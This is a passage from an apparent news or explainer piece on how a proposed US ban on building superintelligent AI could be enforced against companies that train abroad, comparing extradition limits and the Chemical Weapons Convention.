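A company whose executives faced prison in America might train its models abroad. It would need another country with enough chips and electricity, and its executives would still have to take the law into account wherever they lived. Congress can criminalize what Americans do abroad, as it has with bribing foreign officials. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban funding a forbidden system as well as building one, which could make it harder to pay for a foreign laboratory with American money.

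A foreign executive would be harder to prosecute. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, so the threat would be stronger if several countries passed similar laws. Some British lawmakers have called for a ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Such laws would not deter an executive in China who had her government's support and no need to travel.

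The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring each member state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens anywhere, to build chemical weapons. The convention also provides for international inspections, because a government that wanted the weapons would be unlikely to prosecute the people making them for it.
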